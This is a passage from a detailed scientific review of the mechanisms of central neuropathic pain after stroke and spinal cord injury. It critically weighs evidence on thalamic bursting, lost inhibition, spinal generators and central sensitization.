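Craig suggested testing his idea by putting the grill under both hands of patients with central pain. On the affected side the restraint should already be missing, so the warm bars would have nothing left to remove. The grill should either produce no illusion there or just hurt as any cool surface would. In *Thermal Grill Illusion in Post-Stroke Patients*, Matsuda, Igawa and colleagues (2023) tried the grill on 20 people who had had strokes. The two sides hardly differed: pain averaged 1.1 out of 10 on the affected side and 0.8 on the other, and discomfort averaged 2.6 and 2.4. This is a poor test of Craig's prediction because only 11 of the 20 had any pain, the researchers had not selected people with central pain, and the illusion was so weak even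 on the healthy side that its loss would be hard to detect. People with damage around the lateral thalamus and the nearby internal capsule did report more discomfort on the affected side relative to the other. That would fit the prediction that cool bars hurt, but it is a correlation in a small group.

### Where the cold account runs into trouble

In syringomyelia, a fluid-filled cavity in the spinal cord damages the pain and temperature pathway, but only some patients have central pain. This makes it a useful test of Craig's account. If losing cold signals causes the pain, patients with pain should have lost more of those signals than patients without it. Lemos and colleagues describe a functional MRI study of syringomyelia that found no direct relationship between the type of sensation patients had lost and the presence or severity of their pain.

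Hatem, Attal and colleagues (2010), in *Clinical, functional and structural determinants of central pain in syringomyelia*, looked for a difference in other ways. They tested sensation on the hands and shoulders of 37 patients, recorded the brain's responses to laser pulses and electrical stimulation, and used MRI to trace fibres in the cervical cord. None of these measures distinguished the 27 patients with neuropathic pain from the ten without it. With such a small comparison group, they could have missed a moderate difference, but they should have detected a loss that determined who had pain.

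Among the patients with pain, average daily pain was higher when the MRI could trace fewer fibres (a correlation of −0.75), so more damage went with more pain. Damage was worst in the patients who had only spontaneous pain. Those who also had pain from touch or temperature had better-preserved pathways, which makes sense if a stimulus needs surviving fibres to reach the brain. The two kinds of pain may well have different mechanisms, and a theory that explains painful cooling may not explain constant pain. All of these results are correlational.

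Berati and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since stroke patients with thalamic pain sensed temperature no worse than those without it. This is a problem for Craig's explanation. If the grill feels burning to healthy people because their cold signals have fallen by half, then nearly everyone who loses cold signals to a stroke should feel burning too, and most of them don't. Craig accepts that some further factor must determine which lesions cause pain, and suggests differences in how people regulate the state of their bodies. That may be right, but then lost cold signals explain what the pain feels like better than why it occurs.

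Nobody has located the inhibition in people either. Craig lists several possible pathways, including one from the insula to the cingulate cortex and others through the brainstem. His laboratory found cells in the medial thalamus of anaesthetized monkeys that responded to painful stimuli and fired less during harmless cooling or warming. His account requires such cells, but the monkeys had no lesions, so the recordings don't show what happens to them after a stroke.

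The effects of propofol give some support to the broader idea that central pain involves too little inhibition. Doses well below those used for surgery can immediately but temporarily relieve both ongoing central pain and allodynia. Craig's paper mistakenly calls propofol an antagonist of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter; propofol strengthens GABA's effect. The relief is therefore causal evidence that more inhibition can reduce the pain. It can't show where inhibition was lacking, because the drug reaches the whole brain, or even that a lack of inhibition caused the pain, because propofol would reduce overactivity whatever its cause.

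### How a thalamic cell starts to burst

Losing excitation can also make a neuron fire abnormally. The relay cells of the thalamus have two ways of firing, and a shortage of input can switch them from one to the other:

1. In a waking person, steady excitation keeps the voltage of a relay cell fairly close to the level at which it fires. The cell sends single spikes that roughly follow its input.
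2. A lesion of the spinothalamic tract removes much of this excitation. The inside of the cell becomes more negative than usual, which physiologists call hyperpolarization, and the cell falls quiet.
3. The cell's membrane contains T-type calcium channels. At normal waking voltages most of them are inactivated, so they can't open. Hyperpolarization lets them recover.
4. A small input is now enough to open them. Calcium flows in and causes a wave of voltage, and the cell fires a rapid burst of spikes on top of it. The channels then inactivate again, and the cycle can restart once the cell is hyperpolarized.

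A cell that has lost most of its input can therefore respond to a weak signal with a burst of spikes. These bursts are easy to recognize even with an electrode outside the cell, because the first two spikes follow a long silence and come less than 6 milliseconds apart, and the gaps then lengthen until the burst ends. Bursts also occur normally in every mammal during deep sleep, and sometimes in response to ordinary touch.

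Surgeons can record from single thalamic cells in awake patients while deciding where to place a stimulating electrode or a therapeutic lesion. Frederick Lenz and his colleagues at Johns Hopkins have done this for decades, and *Human Thalamic Somatosensory Nucleus (Ventral Caudal, Vc) as a Locus for Stimulation* (Chien, Korzeniewska and colleagues, 2017) reviews the results. In patients with central pain after a complete spinal cord injury, burst rates were highest in the part of the thalamus that represents the numb region of the body. The cells there did not respond to touch anywhere on the body. Between bursts, they also fired fewer single spikes than other cells, as expected of hyperpolarized neurons.

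*Neuronal activity in the region of the thalamic principal sensory* reports that in the amputees, bursting cells were more common in the area representing the stump than in other areas. But according to Chien and colleagues, cells in that area also fired faster between bursts than cells elsewhere. Hyperpolarization therefore probably did not cause their bursting, which suggests that bursting may have more than one cause.

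Other teams found bursts in the medial thalamus. *Spontaneous neuronal hyperactivity in the medial and intralaminar thalamic nuclei of patients* (Chodakiewitz, Rinaldi and colleagues, 1991) reported spontaneous bursting in eight of ten people with pain after a loss of sensory input. In Zurich, Daniel Jeanmonod and colleagues recorded 2,012 cells in 104 patients who were having small lesions made in the medial thalamus. Almost none of the cells responded to touch or movement. Of these unresponsive cells, 45% fired in bursts, and the rhythmic bursts came about four times a second. However, only some of the patients had pain. Others had tinnitus, epilepsy, abnormal movements or psychiatric disorders, and the rhythm was about the same in all of them. If bursting causes all these symptoms, the symptom must depend on which circuit is bursting.

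### Thalamocortical dysrhythmia

Jeanmonod and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás, among others, used these observations to develop a theory called thalamocortical dysrhythmia. Thalamic cells that have lost their input burst in a slow rhythm, and because the thalamus and cortex are connected in loops, the cortex starts to follow the same rhythm. The slow activity then weakens the inhibition between neighbouring patches of cortex, and the neighbours become overactive at high frequencies. According to the theory, the patient feels this high-frequency activity as pain, or hears it as tinnitus if it occurs in the auditory cortex. The theory combines both mechanisms, since lost excitation in the thalamus leads to lost inhibition in the cortex.

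Brain-wave recordings agree with parts of the theory. Patients with neurogenic pain have stronger waves than healthy people between 4 and 9 cycles per second. *High thalamocortical theta coherence in patients with neurogenic pain* describes ten such patients whose thalamic activity and scalp recordings rose and fell together most closely in that band. The typical peak, however, was at 7.7 cycles per second, about twice the rate of the rhythmic bursts that Jeanmonod's team recorded. The theory needs to explain how one gives rise to the other.

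*Persistent EEG overactivation in the cortical pain matrix of neurogenic pain patients* describes six patients who had a lesion surgically made in the central lateral nucleus of the thalamus. A year later, the excess activity in their insula and cingulate cortex had fallen. Because the surgeons intervened on the thalamus, this is better evidence than the other recordings that the thalamus was driving the cortex. It is still a weak test, because there were only six patients and their medication, mood and pain could have changed for other reasons over the year.

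Shyu and Vogt (2009), in *Short-term synaptic plasticity in the nociceptive thalamic-anterior cingulate pathway*, describe work on rats that bears on how bursts might add to the unpleasantness of pain. Stimulating the medial thalamus briefly strengthened the cingulate cortex's responses. A burst of thalamic activity passed effectively into the cingulate cortex, while similar stimulation of fibres from the opposite hemisphere had no such effect. This shows a causal effect at synapses, but it does not show that the bursts recorded in patients cause them pain.

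### Bursting in people without pain

In 1999 Radhakrishnan and colleagues challenged the link between bursting and pain. They recorded from the lateral thalamus in 91 surgical patients, some with chronic pain and others with movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The patients with pain had an average of 1.73 bursting cells per electrode track and the others had 1.14, a difference that was not statistically significant. Of the bursting cells, 57% in the pain group and 47% in the other group met the criteria for bursts that calcium channels produce.

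Chien and colleagues reply that this study mixed many kinds of chronic pain, recorded largely outside the core of the sensory nucleus, and relied on spotting bursts by eye during surgery. The first two objections are fair. Mixing diagnoses could hide a difference that exists only after spinal injury. The third is weaker, since Radhakrishnan and colleagues later checked the timing of the spikes. Their results still leave the question open, because the pain group had about 50% more bursting cells per track, and a study can miss a real difference of that size. The comparison patients also had movement disorders, which may themselves involve thalamic bursting.

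Even if bursting is more common in central pain, it may be a sign of lost sensation and have little to do with pain. Chien and colleagues raise this possibility because the painful area and the numb area overlap in patients with spinal injuries. After researchers cut the spinothalamic tract at chest level in monkeys, bursting increased even in the thalamic areas that represent the arms, yet people with comparable injuries don't usually have pain in their arms. Everyone's thalamus also bursts during deep sleep without causing pain. Recordings can't establish whether bursting causes central pain, because they only show which activity accompanies it.

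### Evoking pain with an electrode

Electrical stimulation gives stronger evidence, because the surgeon produces the activity and asks the patient what it feels like. Stimulating the sensory thalamus of someone with tremor usually produces tingling, touch or vibration, and seldom pain. In patients with chronic pain after damage to the nervous system, the same small currents cause pain more often.

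In *Reorganization of sensory modalities evoked by microstimulation (1998)*, Lenz and his colleagues compared how often stimulating the thalamus caused pain in patients with chronic pain and in patients with movement disorders but no chronic pain. They taught patients before surgery to describe sensations with a standard questionnaire, then stimulated one site after another at the lowest current the patient could feel. In the patients with chronic pain, they separated the sites representing a painful part of the body from those representing a pain-free part. Stimulation caused pain at a larger share of both kinds of site than in the patients with movement disorders.

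The extra pain sites were offset by a similar reduction in sites that produced warmth or cold, not in those that produced tingling, so pain and temperature sites together made up the same share everywhere. Stimulating sites that would have produced warmth or cold in other people seems to have produced pain in these patients. Craig's account links these same sensations, but the finding doesn't show that lost cold signals caused the difference. The idea that sites switch from temperature to pain is also an inference, because nobody stimulated these patients before their injuries.

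The team later varied the pattern of stimulation, delivering bursts of 4 to 100 pulses at 10 to 200 pulses per second. At some sites the feeling changed as the stimulation increased, in one case from tightness to tingling, then warmth, then painful heat. At others even the weakest pattern produced intense pain, and stronger patterns made no difference. These all-or-nothing sites were more common in patients with chronic pain than in patients with tremor. If four slow pulses can produce the full pain at such a site, the exact pattern of a burst probably matters less than whether the cells there are active at all.

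In a patient whose spinal cord had been severed at chest level, stimulation also produced feelings in the legs, although no signal from the legs could reach the brain. Cells in the same part of the thalamus now responded to touch on the chest and abdomen. So where a person feels something depends on which thalamic cells are active, even if an electrode or signals from another part of the body activate them.

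The stimulation studies are causal evidence that activity in the thalamus can produce pain without a painful stimulus to the body. They do not establish whether similar activity causes patients' everyday pain. Even a tiny current also activates fibres passing through from other regions, so the cells beside the electrode may not be responsible for the pain.

### What interventions in rodents add

Researchers can make lesions in rodents and then alter particular cells, which they can't do in people. They usually judge the results by hypersensitivity, meaning the animal pulls its paw away from a lighter touch or milder heat than before. These reflexes can occur without pain, and they don't directly measure the ongoing pain that troubles many patients most.

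Several experiments test the burst account. *Thalamic remodeling underlying below-level neuropathic pain following spinal cord injury* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026) reviews one in which researchers damaged the spinothalamic tract on one side in rats. The rats' paws became hypersensitive, and slices of their sensory thalamus showed increased bursting two weeks later. Ethosuximide, an epilepsy drug that blocks T-type calcium channels, stopped the bursting in the slices and reduced hypersensitivity in living rats. The drug caused both effects, but this does not prove that stopping the bursting reduced the hypersensitivity. In living animals, ethosuximide also reaches T-type channels in the spinal cord and nerves, so it may have reduced hypersensitivity without acting on the thalamus.

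The best evidence for lost inhibition involves the zona incerta, a thin region beneath the thalamus with many inhibitory neurons that project to it. In a rodent model of central pain, zona incerta cells fired less than normal and responded less to touch. This is only a correlation, but Chen and colleagues describe a more direct test in rats with spinothalamic lesions. Stimulating the motor cortex excited some zona incerta cells and suppressed many cells in the posterior thalamus. Most of this suppression disappeared when the researchers switched off the zona incerta with a drug, which shows that the zona incerta inhibits the posterior thalamus. In mice with similar lesions, inhibition in the posterior thalamus had weakened in another way, as one type of GABA receptor did less to limit the release of excitatory transmitter. The lesion, in the neck, had therefore changed synapses in the thalamus,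 far from any dead tissue.

*An inhibitory circuit from central amygdala to zona incerta drives pain-related behaviors* reports that suppressing the inhibitory neurons of the zona incerta made mice hypersensitive on both sides of the body. Activating the same neurons reversed hypersensitivity in mice with an injured nerve. Activating amygdala neurons that inhibit the zona incerta made uninjured mice hypersensitive to touch, pressure, heat and cold. This matters more for the argument about emulations than the lesion studies do, because a change in activity was enough to produce the behaviour without any tissue damage. However, the injured mice had a constricted nerve rather than a brain lesion, and the tests measured only reactions to stimuli.

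Fan, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *The role of spinal neurons targeted by corticospinal neurons in central poststroke*, injected a toxin into the ventral posterior thalamus of mice, which killed many of the neurons there. From the third day, and for at least three weeks, the mice withdrew their hind paws from a filament that had not bothered them before. They did not become more sensitive to heat. After the lesion, gentle touch activated many more corticospinal neurons, which run from the cortex to the spinal cord, and more cells deep in the dorsal horn.

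The researchers then used viruses to target only the spinal neurons that receive input from corticospinal neurons. Permanently silencing these neurons before the lesion prevented the hypersensitivity, and temporarily silencing them after the hypersensitivity had developed reduced it. Mice normally prefer a dark chamber to a light one, but mice with lesions avoided the dark chamber after being touched there over several days. Silencing the spinal neurons during those sessions weakened the avoidance, which suggests that the touch had been unpleasant and had not merely triggered reflexes.

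A brain lesion can therefore produce hypersensitivity partly by changing how the spinal cord processes ordinary touch. But when Fan and colleagues activated the same spinal neurons in mice with an intact thalamus, the mice did not develop the marked sensitivity to touch that follows a lesion. The spinal neurons were necessary for the effect but not sufficient, so the thalamic lesion must also change something else.

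## Pain below a spinal cord injury

A spinal cord injury interrupts the pain and temperature pathway far below the thalamus and usually leaves the brain undamaged. Yet it causes central pain more often than a stroke does. Chen and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis of 24 studies and 6,318 people, in which 57% of people with a spinal cord injury had neuropathic pain. About 30% had it well below the injury, often in legs they could not move or feel.

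Doctors classify this pain by where the person feels it. Each segment of the spinal cord serves a strip of skin called a dermatome. At-level pain is in the dermatome of the injured segment or the three below it, and below-level pain is further down. According to *Neuropathic Pain in the Emergency Setting*, below-level pain is certainly central. At-level pain may be central, arising in the dorsal horn, or peripheral, arising from damaged nerve roots, and doctors often can't tell which.

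*An unusual presentation of neuropathic pain following cervical spinal cord injury* (Chang, Boudier-Revéret et al., 2020) describes a case of at-level pain that was probably central. A 50-year-old man fell two metres and immediately felt a burning, piercing pain across the back of his head, which he rated 9 out of 10. An MRI scan showed a small lesion in the centre of the cord at the second cervical segment, which serves that part of the scalp. His limbs had normal strength and sensation, and an anaesthetic injection around the nerve to the back of the head didn't help. Chang and colleagues think the lesion damaged pain fibres from that one segment as they crossed the cord, but missed the long tracts that carry signals from lower down. One case can't establish this, but it suggests that a very small lesion may be enough to cause central pain.

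The proportions of at-level and below-level pain vary between groups of patients. In *Vitamin D deficiency and neuropathic pain in chronic spinal cord injury*, 96 of 182 people had neuropathic pain. It was at-level in 49 and below-level in 36 (about 20% of all 182). Eleven of the 96 had developed their pain in the first three months. Pain after a spinal cord injury usually starts within a year but can take as long as five. Below-level pain tends to start later than at-level pain and to respond less well to treatment.

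The meta-analysis found no clear link between the severity of an injury and how often pain followed. As with strokes, the amount of damage doesn't explain who ends up in pain. But doctors grade severity by testing movement and sensation, and two people with the same grade may have lost different fibres.

### A generator in the injured cord

Pain in a numb leg needs a source of neural activity, and most researchers have looked for it in the dorsal horn. An injury kills some of the neurons there and cuts others off from fibres that used to excite or inhibit them. In rats with bruised spinal cords, the surviving tissue has less of the enzyme that makes GABA and less of one receptor for glycine, another inhibitory transmitter. Chloride can also build up inside the neurons, which weakens the inhibition that remains. Chen and colleagues also list inflammation and stronger excitatory synapses. Neurons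 in this state respond too strongly to the few signals they still receive, and some start to fire without any stimulus.

Surgeons have recorded abnormal firing of this kind in people. In *Neuropathic pain relief and altered brain networks after dorsal root entry zone microcoagulation*, Falci, Morse and colleagues (2024) studied eight patients with severe below-level pain that no drug had controlled. All had clinically complete injuries, meaning that doctors could find no sensation or movement served by the lowest segments of the cord. The injuries were 3 to 33 years old.

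The dorsal root entry zone is the strip of spinal cord where sensory fibres enter and make their first synapses. The surgeons exposed the cord above and below each injury, inserted an electrode into the zone at successive segments, and recorded for a second at a time. They measured the voltage and frequency of the activity and counted brief fast bursts, which they call spindles. If a recording had three or more spindles along with high voltage and frequency, they classed that part of the zone as hyperactive and destroyed it with an electrically heated needle.

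About twelve days later, all eight patients had almost complete relief. Six had let the surgeons destroy every hyperactive area, above and below the injury. After a year, five of these six still had complete or nearly complete relief, and the sixth had about half as much pain as before. The other two had refused surgery above the injury because they feared losing the use of their arms, and their pain came back within two months.

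The effects were large, and other treatments had failed these patients, but nobody had a sham operation for comparison. The contrast between the six and the two is also weak evidence, because the patients chose which operation to have. One of the two later developed an unstable spine that narrowed the spinal canal, which might by itself have brought the pain back. The study also included eight people with similar injuries and little pain, but they only had brain scans. Surgeons never recorded from their spinal cords, so the results can't show whether the same hyperactivity occurs without pain.

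The operation also destroys healthy tissue. All six patients who had surgery above the injury lost sensation a little further up the body. Their relief suggests that something in the entry zone was helping to cause the pain, but it could have been the incoming fibres or ordinary relay neurons rather than the cells that produced the spindles. One patient developed a new coin-sized patch of pain on the trunk, at the edge of the newly numb area, and rated it 8 out of 10. The surgical lesion may have caused this pain by acting as a small spinal cord injury.

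Another difficulty with a generator near the injury is explaining why the pain is felt in the legs, rectum or genitals, since spinal neurons at mid-back level normally represent the trunk. Falci and colleagues report that hyperactivity between the seventh and tenth thoracic segments can accompany rectal and genital pain, although sensory nerves from those areas enter the cord much lower down. They noticed that this pattern resembles the map of the sympathetic nervous system, which controls blood vessels and internal organs and has many of its spinal neurons in the thoracic cord. They propose that the pain is felt in the regions that the hyperactive segments serve through sympathetic nerves.

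### Routes past the injury

Some of the generators that Falci and colleagues found were below the injury, so their signals would need a way past it. The injury may not have been anatomically complete. A few spinothalamic fibres may survive without carrying any signal the patient can feel or a doctor can detect. Researchers call such an injury "discomplete".

There is good evidence that discomplete injuries exist. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on 11 people with long-standing complete injuries, in which researchers touched or painfully stimulated skin that had no feeling. In six people, the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that represents that skin became active. Signals were evidently reaching the brain past the injury, although this doesn't show that they caused pain.

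Researchers disagree about whether the surviving fibres matter. In 2008 Wasner and colleagues reported that residual spinothalamic pathways predicted who would develop central pain after a spinal cord injury. An MRI study found similar evidence. Scans taken soon after an injury can show bridges of intact tissue beside the damaged area, and patients with wider bridges at the front of the cord later had more neuropathic pain and better pinprick sensation. In another study, people with more intense pain had kept more temperature and vibration sensation below the injury.

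A study by Wydenkeller and colleagues gives less support. They applied brief pulses of heat to the skin and recorded the brain's response, which depends on the spinothalamic pathway. The response was abnormal in 94% of people with below-level pain and in 71% of injured people without neuropathic pain, a difference that was not statistically significant. If surviving fibres caused the pain, people with pain might be expected to have more normal responses. But a normal response requires many fibres to respond together, so a few damaged fibres could carry spontaneous activity to the brain without producing one. The two sets of findings may therefore be compatible. Pain might need a pathway that is too damaged to carry ordinary sensation but can still carry spontaneous activity.

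Falci and colleagues suggest that the signals can instead travel around the injury through sympathetic nerves, which run outside the cord. In an earlier series of patients whose cords were completely severed, operating only below the cut gave excellent relief. If the cords really were severed, surviving spinothalamic fibres can't have carried the signals. The sympathetic route would also explain the group's unusual map of painful regions. But the argument is indirect, since it relies on which operations relieved which pains, not on recordings of signals taking this route.

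The brain scans are inconclusive. Before surgery, activity in the cortical areas for movement and sensation in the lower body tended to fall when activity in the hippocampus and medial prefrontal cortex rose. Twelve days after surgery, this relationship had largely disappeared. Falci and colleagues take the change as evidence of a network separate from the classical pain pathways, but sudden relief from severe pain could easily change activity in regions involved in memory and emotion, whatever route the pain signals had taken.

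### A sodium channel and an immune signal in the rat thalamus

The thalamus may also change after a spinal cord injury and then add activity of its own to the signals it receives. Researchers usually study this by bruising a rat's spinal cord at chest level, waiting about four weeks and recording from the ventral posterior thalamus.

*Changes in electrophysiological properties and sodium channel Nav1.3 expression in thalamic neurons* (Hains, Saab and Waxman, 2005) examines how spinal cord injury affects Nav1.3, a sodium channel that recovers unusually quickly after a neuron fires, letting it fire again sooner. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, neurons in the ventral posterior thalamus made more Nav1.3 after the injury. They also fired more without stimulation, responded more strongly to both gentle and painful stimuli, kept firing for longer afterwards, and responded to larger areas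 of skin. Some of these abnormalities persisted after the researchers cut the cord just above the old injury, so the thalamus was not merely relaying abnormal signals from below the cut.

Hains and colleagues blocked the channel with antisense, short strands of synthetic genetic material that stop cells from making a particular protein. The treatment lowered Nav1.3 in the thalamus and made the neurons' activity more normal. However, they injected it into the fluid around the lower spinal cord, so it could have calmed neurons in the cord, which would then have sent less activity to the thalamus. *MiR-30b Attenuates Neuropathic Pain by Regulating Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel Nav1.3 in Rats* mentions that antisense also reduced hypersensitivity to touch and heat after spinal cord injury, but this too could have resulted from calming neurons in the cord.

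Bursts of firing also changed. Hains, Saab and Waxman (2006), in *Alterations in burst firing of thalamic VPL neurons*, reported that bursts after the injury were shorter and had fewer spikes, with longer gaps between them. This is not what one might expect if stronger bursts meant more pain. Antisense partly reversed the changes.

*Nerve injury induces robust allodynia and ectopic discharges* gives a strong reason to doubt that Nav1.3 is a general cause of neuropathic pain. Mice that could not make the channel still became hypersensitive to touch after researchers tied off a spinal nerve, just as normal mice did. Nav1.3 may still matter in the rats with bruised spinal cords, since their injury was to the cord rather than a nerve. For the argument about emulations, the rat result is a useful example of miscalibration, because a change in one type of channel may have been enough to make thalamic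 neurons far from the injury respond too strongly.

The other candidate is CCL21, a protein that neurons release and that activates microglia, the immune cells of the brain and spinal cord. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Zhao, Waxman and Hains (2007), who found raised levels of CCL21 in the dorsal horn and the ventral posterior thalamus of rats four weeks after injury. To test whether activity from the cord was responsible, they electrically stimulated the spinothalamic region of the cord in uninjured rats, which raised CCL21 in the thalamus. Numbing and then cutting the cord in injured rats lowered it.

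Injecting CCL21 into the thalamus of uninjured rats briefly activated microglia and made the rats withdraw their paws from lighter touches and more quickly from heat. Minocycline, an antibiotic that inhibits microglia, weakened these effects. When Zhao and colleagues injected a CCL21-blocking antibody into the same part of the thalamus in injured rats, the microglia became less reactive, the neurons responded less to brushing, pressure and pinching, and the rats became less sensitive to touch and heat.

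This is better evidence about the thalamus than the Nav1.3 work provides, because the researchers delivered both the protein and the antibody there. It also shows that a chemical change in an uninjured brain can produce hypersensitivity, at least temporarily. Neurons in a dish can package CCL21 and carry it along their fibres, but nobody has traced it from the injured cord to the thalamus in an animal. CCL21 may also act in the cord. After spinal cord injury, mice lacking the protein had less neuropathic pain, which Honjoh and colleagues (2019) linked to fewer inflammatory microglia at the injury and in the lower cord.

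An emulation with only neurons could not reproduce this sequence of events, because it would have no microglia. Its thalamic neurons could still respond too strongly if its builders copied them from a brain in that state or gave them the wrong parameters.

Most of these experiments again measured paw withdrawal, a reflex that the spinal cord can produce without the brain. *Noxious radiant heat evokes bi-component nociceptive withdrawal reflexes* describes tests of such reflexes in 15 people with spinal cord injuries, six of whom had clinically complete injuries. The antibody against CCL21 also had no significant effect on thalamic firing without a stimulus, which is the firing one would most want to reduce in someone with spontaneous pain.

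Researchers can assess spontaneous pain more directly by checking whether an animal comes to prefer a place it associates with relief. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain* reports a study that used this test on animals with bruised spinal cords. Reducing a different sodium channel, Nav1.8, lessened signs of ongoing pain as well as hypersensitive reflexes. Nav1.8 occurs almost exclusively in sensory neurons outside the brain and cord, so the ongoing pain in these animals seems to have depended partly on activity in peripheral nerves.

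Chen and colleagues also describe a newer mouse experiment linking the thalamus to the corticospinal neurons that Fan and colleagues studied after thalamic lesions. After a spinal cord injury, gentle touch activated unusually many cells in the lateral thalamus, and corticospinal neurons grew extra branches into that region. Silencing the touch-responsive thalamic cells reduced both the hypersensitivity and the cortex's response to touch. Destroying corticospinal neurons prevented the hypersensitivity. The experiment shows that thalamic cells contributed to the animals' reactions, but these were again reactions to touch.

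### Comparing injured people with and without pain

Losing feeling and movement in half the body changes the brain whether or not the person is in pain, so comparisons with healthy people are misleading. A meta-analysis that Chen and colleagues cite combined scans of 410 people with spinal cord injuries and 406 healthy people, and found that the injured people had less grey matter in the thalamus on both sides of the brain. The loss might contribute to pain, or it might simply result from the thalamus receiving less input. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers need a third group of people who have similar injuries but no neuropathic pain.

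A week after a spinal injury, more thalamic neurons fired rhythmically in injured rats than in uninjured ones, whether or not the injured rats had become hypersensitive to touch. Stronger responses to stimulation, and firing that continued after the stimulation ended, occurred mainly in the hypersensitive rats. If the researchers had compared only injured and uninjured rats, all of these changes would have looked equally relevant to pain.

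Gustin, Wrigley and colleagues (2014) made the most direct human comparison in *Thalamic activity and biochemical changes in individuals with neuropathic pain*. They examined 12 people with below-level pain after complete chest-level injuries, 11 people with similar injuries but no neuropathic pain, and 21 healthy people. They used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, in which an MRI scanner estimates the amounts of particular chemicals in a block of tissue. The people with pain had three differences that injury alone did not account for. They had less GABA in the thalamus, less N-acetylaspartate (used as a sign of neuron health), and less blood flow around the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory neurons that wraps around the thalamus.

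Chen and colleagues review several other studies with all three groups, though most of them mixed below-level pain with at-level pain:

| Measure | Injured, with pain | Injured, no pain | Healthy | Finding related to pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-acetyl compounds in the thalamus | 7 | 9 | 10 | Lower with pain, and lowest in those with the worst pain |
| An MRI signal that reflects tissue composition | 13 | 17 | 23 | Differences mainly in the lateral thalamus |
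| Correlated activity between the posterior insula and thalamus | 19 | 10 | 25 | Stronger when pain covered more of the body |

In the study that measured tissue composition, pain-related differences were mainly in the lateral thalamus, while injury-related shrinkage was mainly in the medial thalamus. Without the pain-free group, it would have been easy to mistake the shrinkage for a cause of pain.

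Low GABA fits the idea that central pain involves too little inhibition. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Novel Brain-Computer Interface Neuromodulative Intervention* describes the sequence that Gustin's group proposes. The injury leads to a loss of neurons in the ventral posterior thalamus, which normally excite the reticular nucleus. The reticular nucleus then becomes less active and releases less GABA into the rest of the thalamus. This causes thalamocortical dysrhythmia, which keeps the pain going.

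The scans support only parts of this sequence. Spectroscopy measures the total GABA in a block of tissue, most of it inside cells, not how much neurons release at their synapses. The pain-free group also had spinal cord injuries, so injury alone can't explain the low GABA in the group with pain. But the study took its measurements at one point in time, so the low GABA may have caused the pain, resulted from it, or come from another difference between the groups, such as medication or sleep.

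Measuring GABA before and after a treatment might help show whether it affects the pain. In *Cortical Mechanisms Underlying Immersive Interactive Virtual Walking Treatment*, Gustin, Bolding and colleagues (2023) scanned seven people before and after ten days of walking in virtual reality. Their pain fell and their thalamic GABA rose, and Gustin and colleagues suggest that this rise may have produced the relief. But the study had no control group, and Chen and colleagues note that larger rises in GABA did not reliably accompany larger falls in pain.

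Weaker inhibition from the brain down to the spinal cord is another possible cause. Researchers test it by measuring how much one painful stimulus reduces the pain of another. In a study of 17 people with neuropathic pain after a spinal cord injury, this effect was about as strong as in 17 healthy people, but it was weaker in patients with more spontaneous pain. A similar study of 12 patients and 13 healthy people also found no overall loss of inhibition, but patients with more pain had stronger inhibition. With groups this small, either correlation could be due to chance, and neither study supports the idea that a general failure of descending inhibition causes the pain.

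## Central sensitization in the spinal cord

Pain can also increase without damage to the brain or spinal cord. After a burn, both the injured skin and the healthy skin around it hurt more easily than usual, and even a light touch on the healthy skin may be painful. In the early 1980s most researchers attributed this to the nociceptors in the skin, which fire more readily in inflamed tissue. They thought the spinal cord mainly relayed signals to the brain. But nociceptors become more sensitive only at the site of the injury, which can't easily explain why the surrounding skin becomes tender too.

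Woolf (1983), in *Evidence for a central component of post-injury pain hypersensitivity*, tested whether part of the increased sensitivity to pain after injury arises in the central nervous system. He recorded from the motor neurons that make a rat pull its hind paw away from something painful. These neurons normally fired only in response to a painful stimulus to the toes or paw. Woolf then heated the paw repeatedly, enough to inflame it mildly. For several hours afterwards, weaker stimuli, including a light touch, could make the neurons fire, and they responded to stimulation over a larger area of skin. Mendell (2022), in *The Path to Discovery of Windup and Central Sensitization*, adds that this area extended to the opposite side of the body.

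Latremoliere and Woolf (2009), in *Central Sensitization*, describe three tests that placed the change in the central nervous system:

1. Woolf stimulated touch fibres electrically, so the sensitivity of their endings in the skin no longer mattered. Before the burn this had no effect on the motor neurons, but afterwards it made them fire.
2. He numbed the injured skin with a local anaesthetic. If signals from the injury had been sustaining the change, the enlarged area should have shrunk, but it didn't.
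3. He left out the burn and stimulated a nerve in the leg for 20 seconds, strongly enough to activate its C fibres. This produced a similar change that lasted for tens of minutes.

The third test matters most here because it shows that a short burst of activity can make the system more sensitive without any injury. But Woolf measured a withdrawal reflex rather than pain, and a change anywhere between the sensory fibres and the motor neurons could have produced his results. Other researchers soon found very similar changes in dorsal horn neurons, and later in the thalamus, amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex. Woolf attributed only part of the hypersensitivity to central changes, since nociceptors in injured skin also become more sensitive.

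According to *Translational validity of quantitative sensory testing in chronic pain neuro-sensitization*, Woolf and King introduced the term "central sensitization" in 1989. In the 2010 review *Central sensitization*, Woolf recalls that many doctors disliked the idea. They believed that patients with pain but no visible pathology were malingering, seeking drugs or mentally ill.

### Wind-up and long-term potentiation

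Physiologists already knew that spinal neurons can respond more strongly when a stimulus is repeated. In 1965 Lorne Mendell and Patrick Wall published recordings from neurons in the spinal cords of cats, made while stimulating a leg nerve about once a second. When they activated only the thick touch fibres, the neuron they were recording fired the same short burst each time. When they also activated C fibres, a second, later burst appeared and grew longer with each stimulus, an effect they called wind-up.

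Wind-up fades within seconds. To produce it, the stimuli had to come at least once every three seconds, which implies that each one left an effect lasting about that long. The neurons often kept firing for several seconds after the last stimulus. People seem to experience something similar. In a clinical study that Mendell cites, patients reported increasing pain when surgeons stimulated their C fibres at comparable rates.

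Wind-up occurs because C fibres release substance P along with glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter. Together they change the spinal neuron's voltage for seconds, whereas an ordinary synaptic signal lasts only hundredths of a second. If the next signal arrives before the last has faded, the two add up. Central sensitization involves some of the same transmitters, but it builds up over minutes, lasts much longer and can occur without wind-up.

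Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse, so that a single spike in the incoming fibre has a larger effect on the receiving neuron. It is best known from the hippocampus, where researchers study it as a model of memory. *Understanding LTP in pain pathways* (Sandkühler, 2007) reviews evidence that it also occurs where C fibres meet neurons of the dorsal horn. Its early phase lasts up to three hours. The late phase requires the cell to make new proteins and could in principle last for the rest of the animal's life.

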